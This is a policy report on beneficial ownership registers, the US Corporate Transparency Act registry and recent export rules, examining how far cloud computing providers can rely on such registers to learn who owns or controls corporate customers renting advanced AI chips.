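# Government beneficial ownership registers and the verification of corporate cloud customers

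## What beneficial ownership registers are, and why a cloud provider might use one

A beneficial ownership register is a government database in which companies must record their beneficial owners, meaning the natural persons who ultimately own or control them. Governments set up these registers mainly to help investigators and banks identify the people behind companies that criminals use to hide money. Since November 2026, US export rules have given operators of data centers that rent out computing power a reason to find out who ultimately owns or controls their corporate customers.

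### Legal owners and beneficial owners

The legal owner of a company is whoever holds its shares on paper. That may be a person, another company, or a nominee who holds the shares on someone else's behalf. The beneficial owner is the human being at the end of the chain of ownership. The Council of Europe's *Transparency and beneficial ownership* traces the idea to a side effect of company law. Countries offer many types of company and trust so that people can organize their affairs as they like, but this variety also helps criminals hide assets.

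Suppose Anna Vale wants to rent computers without putting her name on the contract. She pays an agent to form Brightwater Ltd, a shell company with a bank account and a mailing address but no staff or business of its own. A second company in another country, Corran Holdings, owns all of Brightwater's shares. A lawyer holds Corran's shares and has privately agreed to vote them as Vale directs and to pass any profit on to her. Vale is therefore the beneficial owner of both companies, although neither lists her as a shareholder. None of this is illegal in itself, and many shell companies serve ordinary purposes, such as owning a building.

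The law usually treats a person as a beneficial owner if they meet either of two tests. The ownership test is met by holding more than a certain share of the company, commonly 25 percent, directly or through other companies. The control test is met by controlling the company in some other way. Vale meets the ownership test because the lawyer holds the shares for her. If the lawyer really owned Corran, and Vale had merely lent Brightwater all its money on terms that let her pick its directors, she would own no shares and would be a beneficial owner only under the control test.

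The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation requires companies to test for ownership and control in parallel, as Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) explains. A company that finds a shareholder with 30 percent must therefore still look for anyone who exercises control. The US definition likewise covers anyone who either owns a large enough share or exercises "substantial control". Control is much harder for an outsider to check than ownership, because shareholdings are normally documented, while a side agreement between two people may leave nothing that a third party could find.

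### Why governments built central registers

The paperwork that creates a company often doesn't identify its real owner. In the United States, companies are formed under state law, and most states require filings that may name a corporation's officers and directors, or the managers and members of a limited liability company (LLC). Those people may not be the beneficial owners, and states differ in how much information they collect, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Brightwater's filing might name an employee of the formation agent. An investigator looking for Vale would then have to work backwards through Corran, using whatever records Corran's home country keeps and will share.

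Banks had a similar problem. They had to find out who owned a corporate customer, and the obvious way was to ask the customer. But a person who had set up a shell company could also lie on the bank's form, and the bank had little to check the answer against.

A central register gives both the investigator and the bank another record to consult. This check is weaker than it may sound because in most systems the company files its own entry, so a bank that compares Brightwater's form with its register entry is comparing two statements from the same source. The register still helps because lying to the government can carry penalties, and a false entry stays on file where others may notice it.

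The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, made registers close to a worldwide norm in March 2022. Its revised Recommendation 24 requires countries to give their authorities access to adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on the true owners of companies. Under FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023), countries can do this through a register kept by a public body or another mechanism that works as efficiently. FATF does not expect countries to rely on a register alone. Its country evaluations showed that countries combining several sources, such as companies' own records and a public register, prevented misuse better than those relying on one. These evaluations compared whole national systems, so they don't show how much a register adds by itself, but they are a reason for providers to be cautious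 about relying on a single lookup to verify a customer.

### Who may look

Registers differ a great deal in who can see them, and there are three basic designs.

Some registers are open only to public authorities and the regulated firms, chiefly banks, that have a legal duty to know their customers. The US registry, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) runs, works this way. A second type is also open to people who can prove a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering. A third type is open to anyone.

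The EU has moved between the last two. As Transparency International EU recounts, a 2015 directive required member states to create registers and open them to members of the public who could show a legitimate interest. A 2018 directive dropped that condition and opened the registers to everyone. The EU's Court of Justice struck down unrestricted access in 2022 on privacy and data protection grounds, and the 2024 legislation restored the legitimate interest condition. Open registers let many more people spot false entries, but they also expose the affairs of owners who have done nothing wrong.

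A register's design matters more to a cloud provider than to a bank. In the EU, a bank is an "obliged entity", a business with anti-money-laundering duties, and must consult the central register when it verifies a customer's owners. A cloud provider is not a public authority, and anti-money-laundering law does not ordinarily treat it as a regulated firm. It can search an open register like anyone else, but it cannot search a closed one, and under the legitimate-interest design it must first show that it has such an interest.

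### Why the question reaches cloud computing

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is cloud computing in which the customer rents processing, storage or networking to run its own software. The chips stay in the provider's building while the customer connects over the internet, possibly from another continent. Export controls are a poor fit for this arrangement because governments designed them for goods that cross borders.

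Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Renting the same chips remained lawful. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations. Chinese companies made use of this by renting chips abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, remotely used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. The technology group Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract with a cloud company in Japan for the use of 15,000 chips.

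BIS narrowed this gap on November 19, 2026, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country. Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of chip power, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. One Nvidia H100 chip rates at a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The requirement exempts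 commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

Ownership matters because the rule also depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A customer with an address, directors and a bank account in Singapore can still count as Chinese under the rule if the company at the top of its ownership chain is headquartered in Shanghai. BIS therefore requires data centers to investigate whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, directly or through other companies. Chip sellers face much the same task. Export licensing for the chips already depends on where the buyer is headquartered, wherever in the world the buyer operates, so Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to analyze ultimate beneficial ownership.

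Nobody has published a count of how often restricted companies rent through fronts, but reporters have documented individual cases. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips it cannot buy*, which draws on documents that Bloomberg reviewed, reports that the Chinese group Alibaba used Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, a Singaporean computing company. Alibaba used a Singaporean shell company rather than signing with Megaspeed directly. A Cayman Islands entity, which Alibaba ultimately owned, controlled the shell company. The structure is almost the same as in the Brightwater and Corran case, with a corporation in Vale's place.

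Hardware buyers have also used shell companies to hide their ownership. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* reports that an appliance company in eastern China ordered 300 servers for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker arranged for the company to set up a Malaysian shell company that concealed the Chinese parent.

A cloud provider's ownership can be as hard to trace as a customer's. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. According to the Thai newspaper Thairath, the company passed from a Chinese gaming group to a British Virgin Islands entity and then, in November 2023, to a Singaporean shell company.

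These cases are probably a poor guide to the customers providers will see from now on. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that rented chips abroad was generally not breaking any US export rule, so it had no strong legal reason to disguise itself, though some still avoided dealing with providers directly. The new rule gives such companies a reason, so fronts will very likely become more common among customers large enough to cross the threshold.

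The idea that cloud companies should check ownership is older than the rule. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) borrowed it from banking and suggested that providers of advanced AI computing identify a customer's key personnel and all its beneficial owners. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) added that only a limited number of customers, mostly large corporations, rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. This makes the task look more manageable, because a provider can investigate those customers thoroughly without putting every small account through the same process. But a customer that wants to avoid scrutiny will try not to look like a large one. Tan notes that it can spread its work over several data centers, sign up through anonymous shell companies and mask its location.

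The export rules remain looser inside the United States. The November rule concerns overseas data centers, and Tan points out that selling chips to a company that operates in the United States is not an export, even when the company has a foreign parent. The House of Representatives has passed a Remote Access Security Act that would extend export controls to remote use. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a separate proposal, the Cloud Security Act, that would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

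### Four tests for a register

When a cloud provider must know who owns or controls a corporate customer, four things determine whether it can rely on a government register for that customer.

1. Does the register cover the customer? Coverage depends on where a company formed, where it does business and what exemptions the law allows. The exemptions can be enormous: GAO calculates that the one FinCEN introduced in March 2025 released over 99 percent of the entities that previously had to report.
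2. May the provider query it? A complete and accurate register is of no direct use to a company that has no right to look.
3. Is the entry true? Vale could name the lawyer as Brightwater's beneficial owner, and somebody would have to notice.
4. Does the entry answer what the provider needs to know? A register names people, whereas the November rule depends on where a parent company has its headquarters. An accurate entry could give Vale's name and leave out Corran altogether. Some registers go further, and Transparency International EU singles out Latvia's for displaying the full chain of ownership. But a big listed company may have no individual owner above 25 percent, and for a subsidiary of such a company the name of the parent is exactly what the provider is after.

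## What a cloud provider has to find out about a company's owners

What a cloud provider must find out about a customer's owners depends on which US rule it is trying to satisfy. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud customers concerns the people who own at least a quarter of the customer or control it. BIS's affiliates rule of September 2025 concerns companies on a US trade blacklist and the firms they own. The remote-access rule of November 2026 concerns the location of a corporate parent. A customer can pass one test and fail another. A register that records only people is far more useful for the 2024 proposal than for the two export rules.

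### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

The most detailed US plan for identity checks in the cloud is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule BIS proposed on January 29, 2024. It was mainly a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers to steal data and spy, then moved quickly to new ones, sometimes through foreign resellers that might not keep track of their customers. The proposal carried out a January 2021 presidential order that called for providers to verify foreign customers, and an October 2023 order that added duties concerning resellers and foreigners who train large AI models.

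A rule proposed by the US Department of Commerce would have required every US provider of infrastructure as a service to have a customer identification program, a written procedure for identifying customers and their beneficial owners and verifying their identities. The draft text, listed in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, uses the usual ownership and control tests to identify beneficial owners and sets the ownership threshold at 25 percent.

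A beneficial owner must be an individual, so a parent company cannot be one, however much it owns. The definition has no formula for counting shares that someone holds through another company, and BIS asked the public what "substantial control" should mean.

Before opening an account for a foreign company, a provider would have had to collect:

- the company's name, including any other names it does business under, its principal place of business and the jurisdiction whose law governs it
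- the names of its beneficial owners
- the places from which it will use the service
- its means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address, a telephone number and the internet addresses from which anyone uses or administers the account.

Foreign beneficial owners would have had to give identifying details too. BIS left out national identification numbers because public feedback had persuaded it that checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. This would have spared providers some work but made registers harder to use, because a provider with only a name and an address cannot always tell whether the person in a register entry is its customer's owner or someone else with the same name.

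Collecting owners' names would have been new for much of the industry. BIS had received 21 comments on a preliminary notice in September 2021. Commenters reported that providers did not all collect the same customer data but normally asked for an email address and a payment method, neither of which identifies a company's owners. BIS nevertheless believed that many providers already collected the information on its list.

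The provider would then have had to verify the identities before opening the account, using documents, other methods or both. It could have designed its own procedure according to risk, as long as the procedure let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer and its beneficial owners were. Neither the verification provisions nor BIS's summary of the 2021 comments mentions FinCEN's registry or any other government register. The comments came in before FinCEN's registry opened. Searching a register would presumably have counted as a "non-documentary" method, but only where the provider had a right to search. Providers have no right to search FinCEN's registry.

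After an account opened, customers would have had to report new beneficial owners, and providers would have had to recheck customers' information periodically. Providers would have had to keep their records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Those records would have included an explanation of how the provider resolved any substantive discrepancy, such as a company form and a register entry that named different owners.

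### Foreign customers, resellers and failed checks

The proposal was aimed at foreigners, so a provider would first have had to work out who was foreign. An account fell outside the rule if the customer and all its beneficial owners were "US persons", which covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and anyone located in the United States. Forming a company in Delaware would not have been enough to avoid the rule. If Anna Vale, the hidden owner in the earlier example, lived abroad and had no US citizenship or permanent residency, she would have been a foreign beneficial owner of her Delaware company.

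A provider cannot tell whether a customer is exempt until it knows who owns the customer, and finding that out is the hard part of the check. A customer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could name an American as its only owner, and a provider that believed this would treat it as exempt from the whole rule. The draft tried to address this by requiring "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person. Much would have depended on how much diligence counted as reasonable, since most such claims are true and providers would not want to investigate them all.

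The proposal did not require a provider to immediately cut off a foreign customer it could not verify. The provider's program had to set out when the provider would refuse an account, what limited use it would allow while it kept trying to verify the customer, and when it would close the account. The provider also had to offer some remedy to legitimate customers who failed the check. Each year it would have told the Commerce Department how many foreign customers remained unverified, when it would shut off their accounts, and how it would stop them from opening new ones.

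Resellers needed separate treatment because a US provider may never deal with the companies that end up using its machines. Under the draft text, a US provider would have had to ensure that each foreign reseller ran its own identification program, and to give the Department a copy of the program within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix problems, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. American resellers would have counted as providers themselves, but foreign subsidiaries of US providers would not.

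The Commerce Department could also exempt a provider from the identification program entirely if the provider ran a good enough program to detect and deter abuse, for example by watching for suspicious account activity. Some commenters had opposed any exemptions. Others doubted that identity checks would work at all, since capable hackers would get around them. If that objection is right, monitoring what customers do may work better against hackers than asking who owns the customers. The objection is less persuasive for export controls, because the same computing work can be lawful for one owner and unlawful for another.

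BIS does not appear to have issued a final version. In March 2025, AGORA still listed the rule as proposed. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the provisions on foreign resellers and AI training. He left in place the 2021 order behind the basic identity check. Providers therefore do not have to apply the 25 percent test now, but it is a guide to what a future cloud rule might require.

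### The affiliates rule

The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign companies and other organizations that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a license to send them many American goods, and BIS often refuses to grant one. Until September 2025, the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its subsidiaries, unless BIS had listed those too. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary and buy through it, so BIS spent a lot of effort adding such subsidiaries to the list one by one.

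BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) replaced this system on September 29, 2025. Entity List restrictions now applied automatically to any foreign company that was at least 50 percent owned by listed entities. The rule extended similar treatment to companies owned by listed military end users and certain sanctioned parties. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions. OFAC counts ownership "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate", so two listed companies that own 25 percent each are enough to meet the threshold.

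The rule moved much of the work from BIS to exporters. Exporters had been able to check a customer's name against a government screening list, but that list would no longer contain every restricted company. They now had an affirmative duty to determine who owned the other parties to a deal, and BIS could hold them strictly liable, so an honest mistake would not be a defense. If an exporter knew that a listed company owned part of a customer but not how much, it had to determine the share, apply for a license or find an exception. Significant minority stakes and shared board members were warning signs that called for more investigation.

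BIS acknowledged that the analysis would take longer than checking a list, especially when a company on the list was privately held and little ownership information was public. It pointed exporters to commercial screening firms that already did the same calculation for sanctions.

The rule applied for only six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the US-China trade truce. Extending a one-year suspension by only two months suggests that BIS wanted to delay a decision on the rule's future. BIS has also said that it will consider public comments on the rule in later rulemaking, so the rule could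 return in a different form.

Even in force, the affiliates rule would have had a limited effect on cloud rentals, because it applies to exports and BIS has generally not treated renting out computing power as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that this holds for software on an American server only if foreign users cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. This treatment does not cover a provider that lets customers download controlled software or a company that ships servers to a customer's building.

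The affiliates rule has lapsed, but OFAC's 50 percent rule for sanctions is still in force. It generally bars Americans from any dealings with a company if blocked persons own half or more of it. A US cloud provider therefore already needs to calculate how much of a corporate customer belongs to owners on the sanctions list.

### Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters

The headquarters test for chip buyers dates from November 2023, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that it still applies. The guidance doesn't specify what ownership percentage makes one company the parent of another. This hardly matters for a wholly owned subsidiary, but it leaves unclear which owner, if any, counts as a joint venture's parent.

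A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) applies the same idea to cloud users. Applicants for certain chip licenses must list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The company that receives the chips must also run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users. This is closer than the 2024 proposal to a working ownership check on cloud customers, but it is only a condition of particular licenses.

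The November 2026 remote-access rule made the location of a customer's parent company matter in many more cases. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. The license requirement depends on what the exporter knows about the data center's customers. In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. A seller or data center operator that avoids asking about parent companies is therefore taking a legal risk.

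Providers also have to keep checking after they buy the chips. Morrison Foerster point out that the rule covers later changes in use, so a data center that bought its chips for local customers may need a license if it starts serving Chinese-owned ones. The threshold of 12 million units applies to the total at one data center, or across several that operate as a linked whole. If computing for all restricted customers counts toward that total, as the wording suggests, ten customers that each rent the equivalent of 80 H100 chips could together push a provider over the limit, even though none would come close alone. The provider would then need to know the parent companies of fairly small customers as well as those of the biggest ones. This weakens the case made in *Governing Through the Cloud* for concentrating on the few customers large enough to train the most advanced models. BIS is taking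 comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster advise companies to raise the way it adds up computing power, among other points.

Under the November rule, a company's ownership can also exempt it from needing a license. The rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but generally exempts buyers that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. A company might therefore want to exaggerate an American connection as well as hide a Chinese one.

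The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over cloud access, but it does not include a separate ownership check. If Congress enacted it and the affiliates rule returned, BIS could apply the 50 percent test directly to companies that rent computing power.

### One customer under each test

Suppose customer C is a Singaporean company that wants to rent many chips. Its founder, F, owns 40 percent, and a holding company, H, owns the other 60 percent. L, a company on the Entity List, owns 50 percent of H; a private investor, P, owns 40 percent; and a few small shareholders own the remaining 10 percent. Multiplying the percentages along each chain gives each owner's share of C.

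| Owner | Calculation | Share of C |
|---|---|---|
| F, the founder | held directly | 40% |
| L, the listed company | 50% of H's 60% | 30% |
| P, the investor | 40% of H's 60% | 24% |
| H's small shareholders | 10% of H's 60% | 6% |

Under the 2024 proposal, F is a beneficial owner. P's 24 percent share of C is too small to qualify by shareholding alone, but if P owned 42 percent of H instead of 40, its share of C would be 25.2 percent, which is enough. The definition also covers anyone who "owns or controls" a quarter of the customer. If L had agreed to vote its shares in H as P directed, P would control H and therefore H's 60 percent of the votes in C. P's status therefore depends on whether such an agreement exists, which cannot be determined from the shareholdings.

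L owns more than 25 percent of C but is not a person, so the provider would have to look for the people behind it. If stakes are multiplied along the chain, someone would need about 83 percent of L to hold 25 percent of C. No such person exists if L belongs to a government or to thousands of small investors, and the provider could end up with F as the only beneficial owner. In that case, if C were a Delaware company and F an American, C would be exempt from the proposed rule unless a foreigner exercised substantial control over it.

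The affiliates rule, if it were in force, would give a different answer. L owns 50 percent of H, so H would be subject to the same restrictions as L. H owns 60 percent of C, so C would be subject to them too. L's share of C is only 30 percent when the two stakes are multiplied, but C would still be restricted because the restriction passes down every link of 50 percent or more. This is how OFAC applies the rule that BIS copied. In a chain of four links at exactly 50 percent each, the company at the bottom would be restricted even though the listed company's economic share in it would be just 6.25 percent.

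The threshold is also abrupt. If L sold 1 percent of H to P, L's share of C would fall only from 30 to 29.4 percent. But a listed company would no longer own half of H, so neither H nor C would be restricted automatically. L's stake would still be a warning sign. If L sold to another listed company instead, the two stakes would add up to 50 percent and the restriction would stay.

For the headquarters test, the provider has to decide who C's ultimate parent is. H is the obvious immediate parent, with 60 percent of C. It is less clear whether L controls H, because holding exactly half of H's shares may let L block decisions but not make them. If L controls H, and L has its headquarters in Shanghai and no parent of its own, C counts as Chinese. If nobody controls H, H is arguably the ultimate parent, and the location of its headquarters determines whether C counts as Chinese. To establish whether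 L controls H, the provider would need to see H's voting rules, the rights to appoint its directors, or accounts showing whether L treats H as a subsidiary.

The headquarters test does not depend on whether L is on the Entity List. A company in Germany that is on the list would trigger the affiliates rule but pass the headquarters test, while an unlisted company in Shanghai could fail the headquarters test without triggering the affiliates rule.

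### What a register of people would show

Suppose C has filed a complete and honest entry in a register of natural persons with a 25 percent threshold. The entry names F but not P, whose share is too small, or H and L, which are not people. It would be a good answer to the 2024 proposal, but a provider that relied on it for the export rules would miss the company that matters under those rules.

If the register gives the size of each owner's share, the provider might still notice that F's 40 percent leaves 60 percent unexplained, and it can ask C who holds the rest. If the register gives only names, F could easily look like the sole owner. This gap appears even though everyone has told the truth. A false entry or an undisclosed nominee would make it worse.

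A beneficial ownership register may also fail to show that a state owns a company. When a government ministry owns a company outright, usually no individual owns 25 percent of it. EU rules require a company that cannot identify a beneficial owner to report its senior managers instead. A provider that mistook those managers for owners might record a Singaporean executive as the owner of a Chinese state enterprise. To find the parent, the provider would need information about companies, such as a list of shareholders at each level, the parent's accounts or a register that shows the whole ownership chain.

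The legal consequences of missing L also differ. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider that had checked C's entry carefully could have argued that it held a reasonable belief about who owned C. Under the remote-access rule, the question would be whether the company transferring the chips knew about a Chinese parent or had avoided finding out, and an unexplained 60 percent would count against it. The affiliates rule imposes strict liability, so an exporter could be liable for an unlicensed shipment to C even if the register entry was true and the exporter had read it correctly.

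## Which companies the US registry covers

FinCEN's registry now covers only companies that formed abroad and then registered to do business in a US state. When the registry opened in January 2024, about 32.5 million companies had to report their owners to it, most of them small American firms. The Treasury exempted nearly all of them by regulation, provisionally in March 2025 and permanently in August 2026. Twenty states and the District of Columbia are suing to reverse that decision.

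### The registry as first built

Congress enacted the CTA on January 1, 2021, and FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) set out the details. Filing began on January 1, 2024. The rule applied to corporations, LLCs and any other entity created by filing a document with a secretary of state or similar office. It also applied to foreign companies that had filed such a document to do business in a state. It did not cover partnerships or trusts set up by private agreement, or foreign companies that never registered in any state.

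Each company reported its legal and trade names, its US address, where it was formed and its tax number. For each beneficial owner, it gave a full legal name, date of birth, address and the number of an identity document such as a passport, and attached an image of the document. An owner could instead use a FinCEN identifier, a personal number that FinCEN issues to people who send it their details directly. This let someone who owned many companies avoid giving each one a passport copy. Companies created from 2024 onward also had to name up to two "company applicants": the person who filed the formation papers and the person who directed the filing.

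Companies did not have to disclose the size of each owner's stake or the other companies in the ownership chain. A complete report from customer C in the earlier example would therefore have named only its founder, F.

Companies that existed before 2024 had until January 1, 2025 to file. Those formed or registered during 2024 had 90 days, and those formed or registered later had 30. Companies also had to correct errors and report changes. FinCEN estimated that filing would take about 90 minutes for a company with a simple structure and nearly 11 hours for one with a complex structure.

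The CTA exempted 23 categories of entity. Many are financial businesses, such as banks, credit unions, insurers, securities brokers and investment funds. Others include government bodies, public utilities, tax-exempt organizations, accounting firms and companies that file reports with the securities regulator. FinCEN officials told GAO that Congress exempted some of these entities because it thought the government could get their ownership information elsewhere, and others because it considered them less likely to launder money.

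Two of the exemptions from reporting matter most for cloud computing. The first covered any "large operating company", meaning one with a physical US office, at least 21 full-time employees and annual gross receipts above $5 million. The second covered subsidiaries that were controlled or wholly owned by certain kinds of exempt company. FinCEN worded the second exemption this way so that outside owners could not stay hidden when an exempt company owned only part of the business.

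Many of the biggest cloud customers would therefore never have appeared in the registry. It was aimed mainly at small companies with few staff, as most fronts are. But a front for a large foreign group could still have avoided registration. Alibaba, for example, has shares that trade in New York and reports to the US securities regulator, so a Delaware shell company that it wholly owned would probably have been exempt even under the original rule.

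### The court cases

Two federal judges in Texas stopped the January 2025 deadline from taking effect, as FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) recounts. On December 3, 2024, the judge in *Texas Top Cop Shop v. Garland* barred the government from enforcing the CTA and suspended the reporting deadlines nationwide. The Supreme Court put that order on hold on January 23, 2025, while the government appealed. But the judge in a second case, *Smith v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, had already suspended the reporting rule, and that suspension lasted until February 18.

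FinCEN then gave most companies until March 21 to file and said it would reconsider its deadlines in the meantime. On March 2, the Treasury stopped enforcing the CTA against US citizens and domestic companies. The interim rule exempting them followed on March 26.

The courts had not yet settled whether the CTA was constitutional. In 2024, in a separate case, a small-business association had persuaded a federal judge in Alabama that Congress had exceeded its powers. Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit Upholds Corporate Transparency Act* explains that the judge saw the CTA as regulating incorporation, which he considered a local, non-commercial activity.

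The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on December 16, 2025. According to Cranfill Sumner's *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains Unsettled*, the court reasoned that the CTA concerns how companies operate after they form and limits their ability to operate anonymously. The court regarded this as economic activity and held that Congress could rationally find that such activity as a whole affects interstate commerce. It also rejected the argument that compulsory reporting violates the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, as Hardy, Granwell and Danch (2025) note in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*.

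Bloomberg Government reported in *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025) that the ruling lifted an order protecting the association's members from enforcement. The ruling made little practical difference because the interim rule had already exempted US companies.

The association asked the Supreme Court to review the decision in April 2026, and a second petition came from a case in the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas. In October the Court declined to hear two challenges to the CTA, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. These were presumably the same two cases. The refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in place, so the law that created the registry remains in force. A future administration could bring US companies back into the registry by issuing a new rule, without new legislation.

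### Why FinCEN exempted US companies

The CTA allows the Treasury Secretary to exempt further classes of company after finding that their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to agencies that deal with crime, intelligence and national security. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must also agree in writing, which both did in March 2025.

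FinCEN's main argument for the exemption was cost. Most of the companies were small, legitimate businesses, and FinCEN estimated that the exemption would save about $9 billion a year, or roughly $280 for each of the 32.5 million companies. It had no comparable figure for the reports' value to investigators. It acknowledged that it had been unable to do the analysis needed to estimate that value and that its earlier estimates were partly speculative. FinCEN therefore relied on judgment when it concluded that the costs outweighed the benefits.

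FinCEN also accepted that the exemption could create risks, but said investigators had other sources, above all the information banks must collect about corporate customers under the customer due diligence (CDD) rule.

FinCEN kept the reporting requirement for foreign companies because it considered them a greater threat to national security. It was also less concerned about the burden on them, since President Trump had ordered agencies to reduce burdens on Americans. That order also led FinCEN to exempt Americans who own foreign companies.

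Part of FinCEN's reasoning undercuts the new rule, which exempts companies based on where they were formed rather than who owns them. FinCEN cited two of the original exemptions as evidence that Congress was worried about foreign ownership. An inactive company qualified only if no foreign person owned any part of it, and an entity that assists a tax-exempt organization qualified only if its sole owners were US citizens or permanent residents. Yet the new rule exempts a Delaware company owned entirely by foreigners, although such a company presents much of the risk that FinCEN described.

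The final rule made the exemption permanent when it took effect on August 14, 2026. It also made smaller changes. For example, foreign companies no longer have to name Americans who helped them register, and Americans with FinCEN identifiers no longer have to keep their details up to date. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business Owners*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the rule would relieve law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security."

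FinCEN put the rule into effect on the day it was published. GAO's legal review, *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026), concluded that FinCEN had wrongly relied on an exception to the usual 60-day delay for major rules. Those 60 days ended in October, so the error probably matters little now.

### GAO's criticism

GAO examined the interim rule in May 2026 and found no analysis in it supporting the claim that reports from US companies would not be highly useful. The claim also conflicted with the Treasury's own 2024 money laundering assessment, which described the lack of timely ownership information as the most significant and longstanding gap in the US system. GAO also cited recent cases. In one, a money launderer linked to the Sinaloa Cartel used a series of Wyoming shell companies to disguise drug money. The group laundered about $16.5 million.

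These cases show that criminals use American shell companies, but not how often. FinCEN officials told GAO that their agency's alert about Mexican cartels using US companies to smuggle oil was likewise based on specific instances and was not evidence of systemic abuse.

According to GAO, the United States places almost no restrictions on foreigners who want to form a company there, and the process is generally the same as for a resident. This matters to cloud providers because a foreigner who wants to stay out of the registry can form a new company in Delaware instead of registering an existing foreign one. GAO added that a criminal group abroad could use people inside the United States to set up a company.

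GAO doubted that banks could fill the gap. Some transactions never pass through a bank that has to check ownership, and a bank learns who owns a company when the company becomes a customer, which may be long after it formed. In February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners each time the company opens another account, unless the bank has reason to doubt what it already knows or its own risk procedures require a check. The banks' records are little help to a cloud provider, because they exist for the banks and for law enforcement.

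GAO recommended that FinCEN identify ways to reduce the risks from the exemptions. FinCEN disagreed, saying that reports from US companies were not useful enough to justify the burden, that banks' checks already reduced the risk, and that the Treasury was prioritizing national security and other high-risk areas. The recommendation remains open.

FinCEN and GAO disagree partly about timing. The CTA requires the Treasury to keep exempt companies under review and to report to Congress within 90 days if it determines that a class of them is involved in significant abuse. FinCEN told GAO that it wanted to finish the rule before starting that review. It therefore made the largest exemption in the registry's history permanent before doing the review that might have shown whether the exemption was safe.

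### How many companies remain

Published figures for how many companies the registry still covers range from under 12,000 to 124,000. Much of the disagreement comes from treating counts of different things as equivalent.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 32,556,929 | Companies that FinCEN expected to report under the 2022 rule |
| About 20,000 | Foreign companies that had not filed in 2024 and that FinCEN expected to file in the first year after March 2025 |
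| About 5,000 a year | Foreign companies that FinCEN expected to register in the United States and file for the first time |
| 11,667 a year | The average of the two previous figures over three years |
| 123,733 a year | People whom FinCEN expected to apply for FinCEN identifiers or update them |
| About 16.4 million | Reports in the registry in March 2026 |
| About 15,000 | Reports in the registry from foreign companies in March 2026 |

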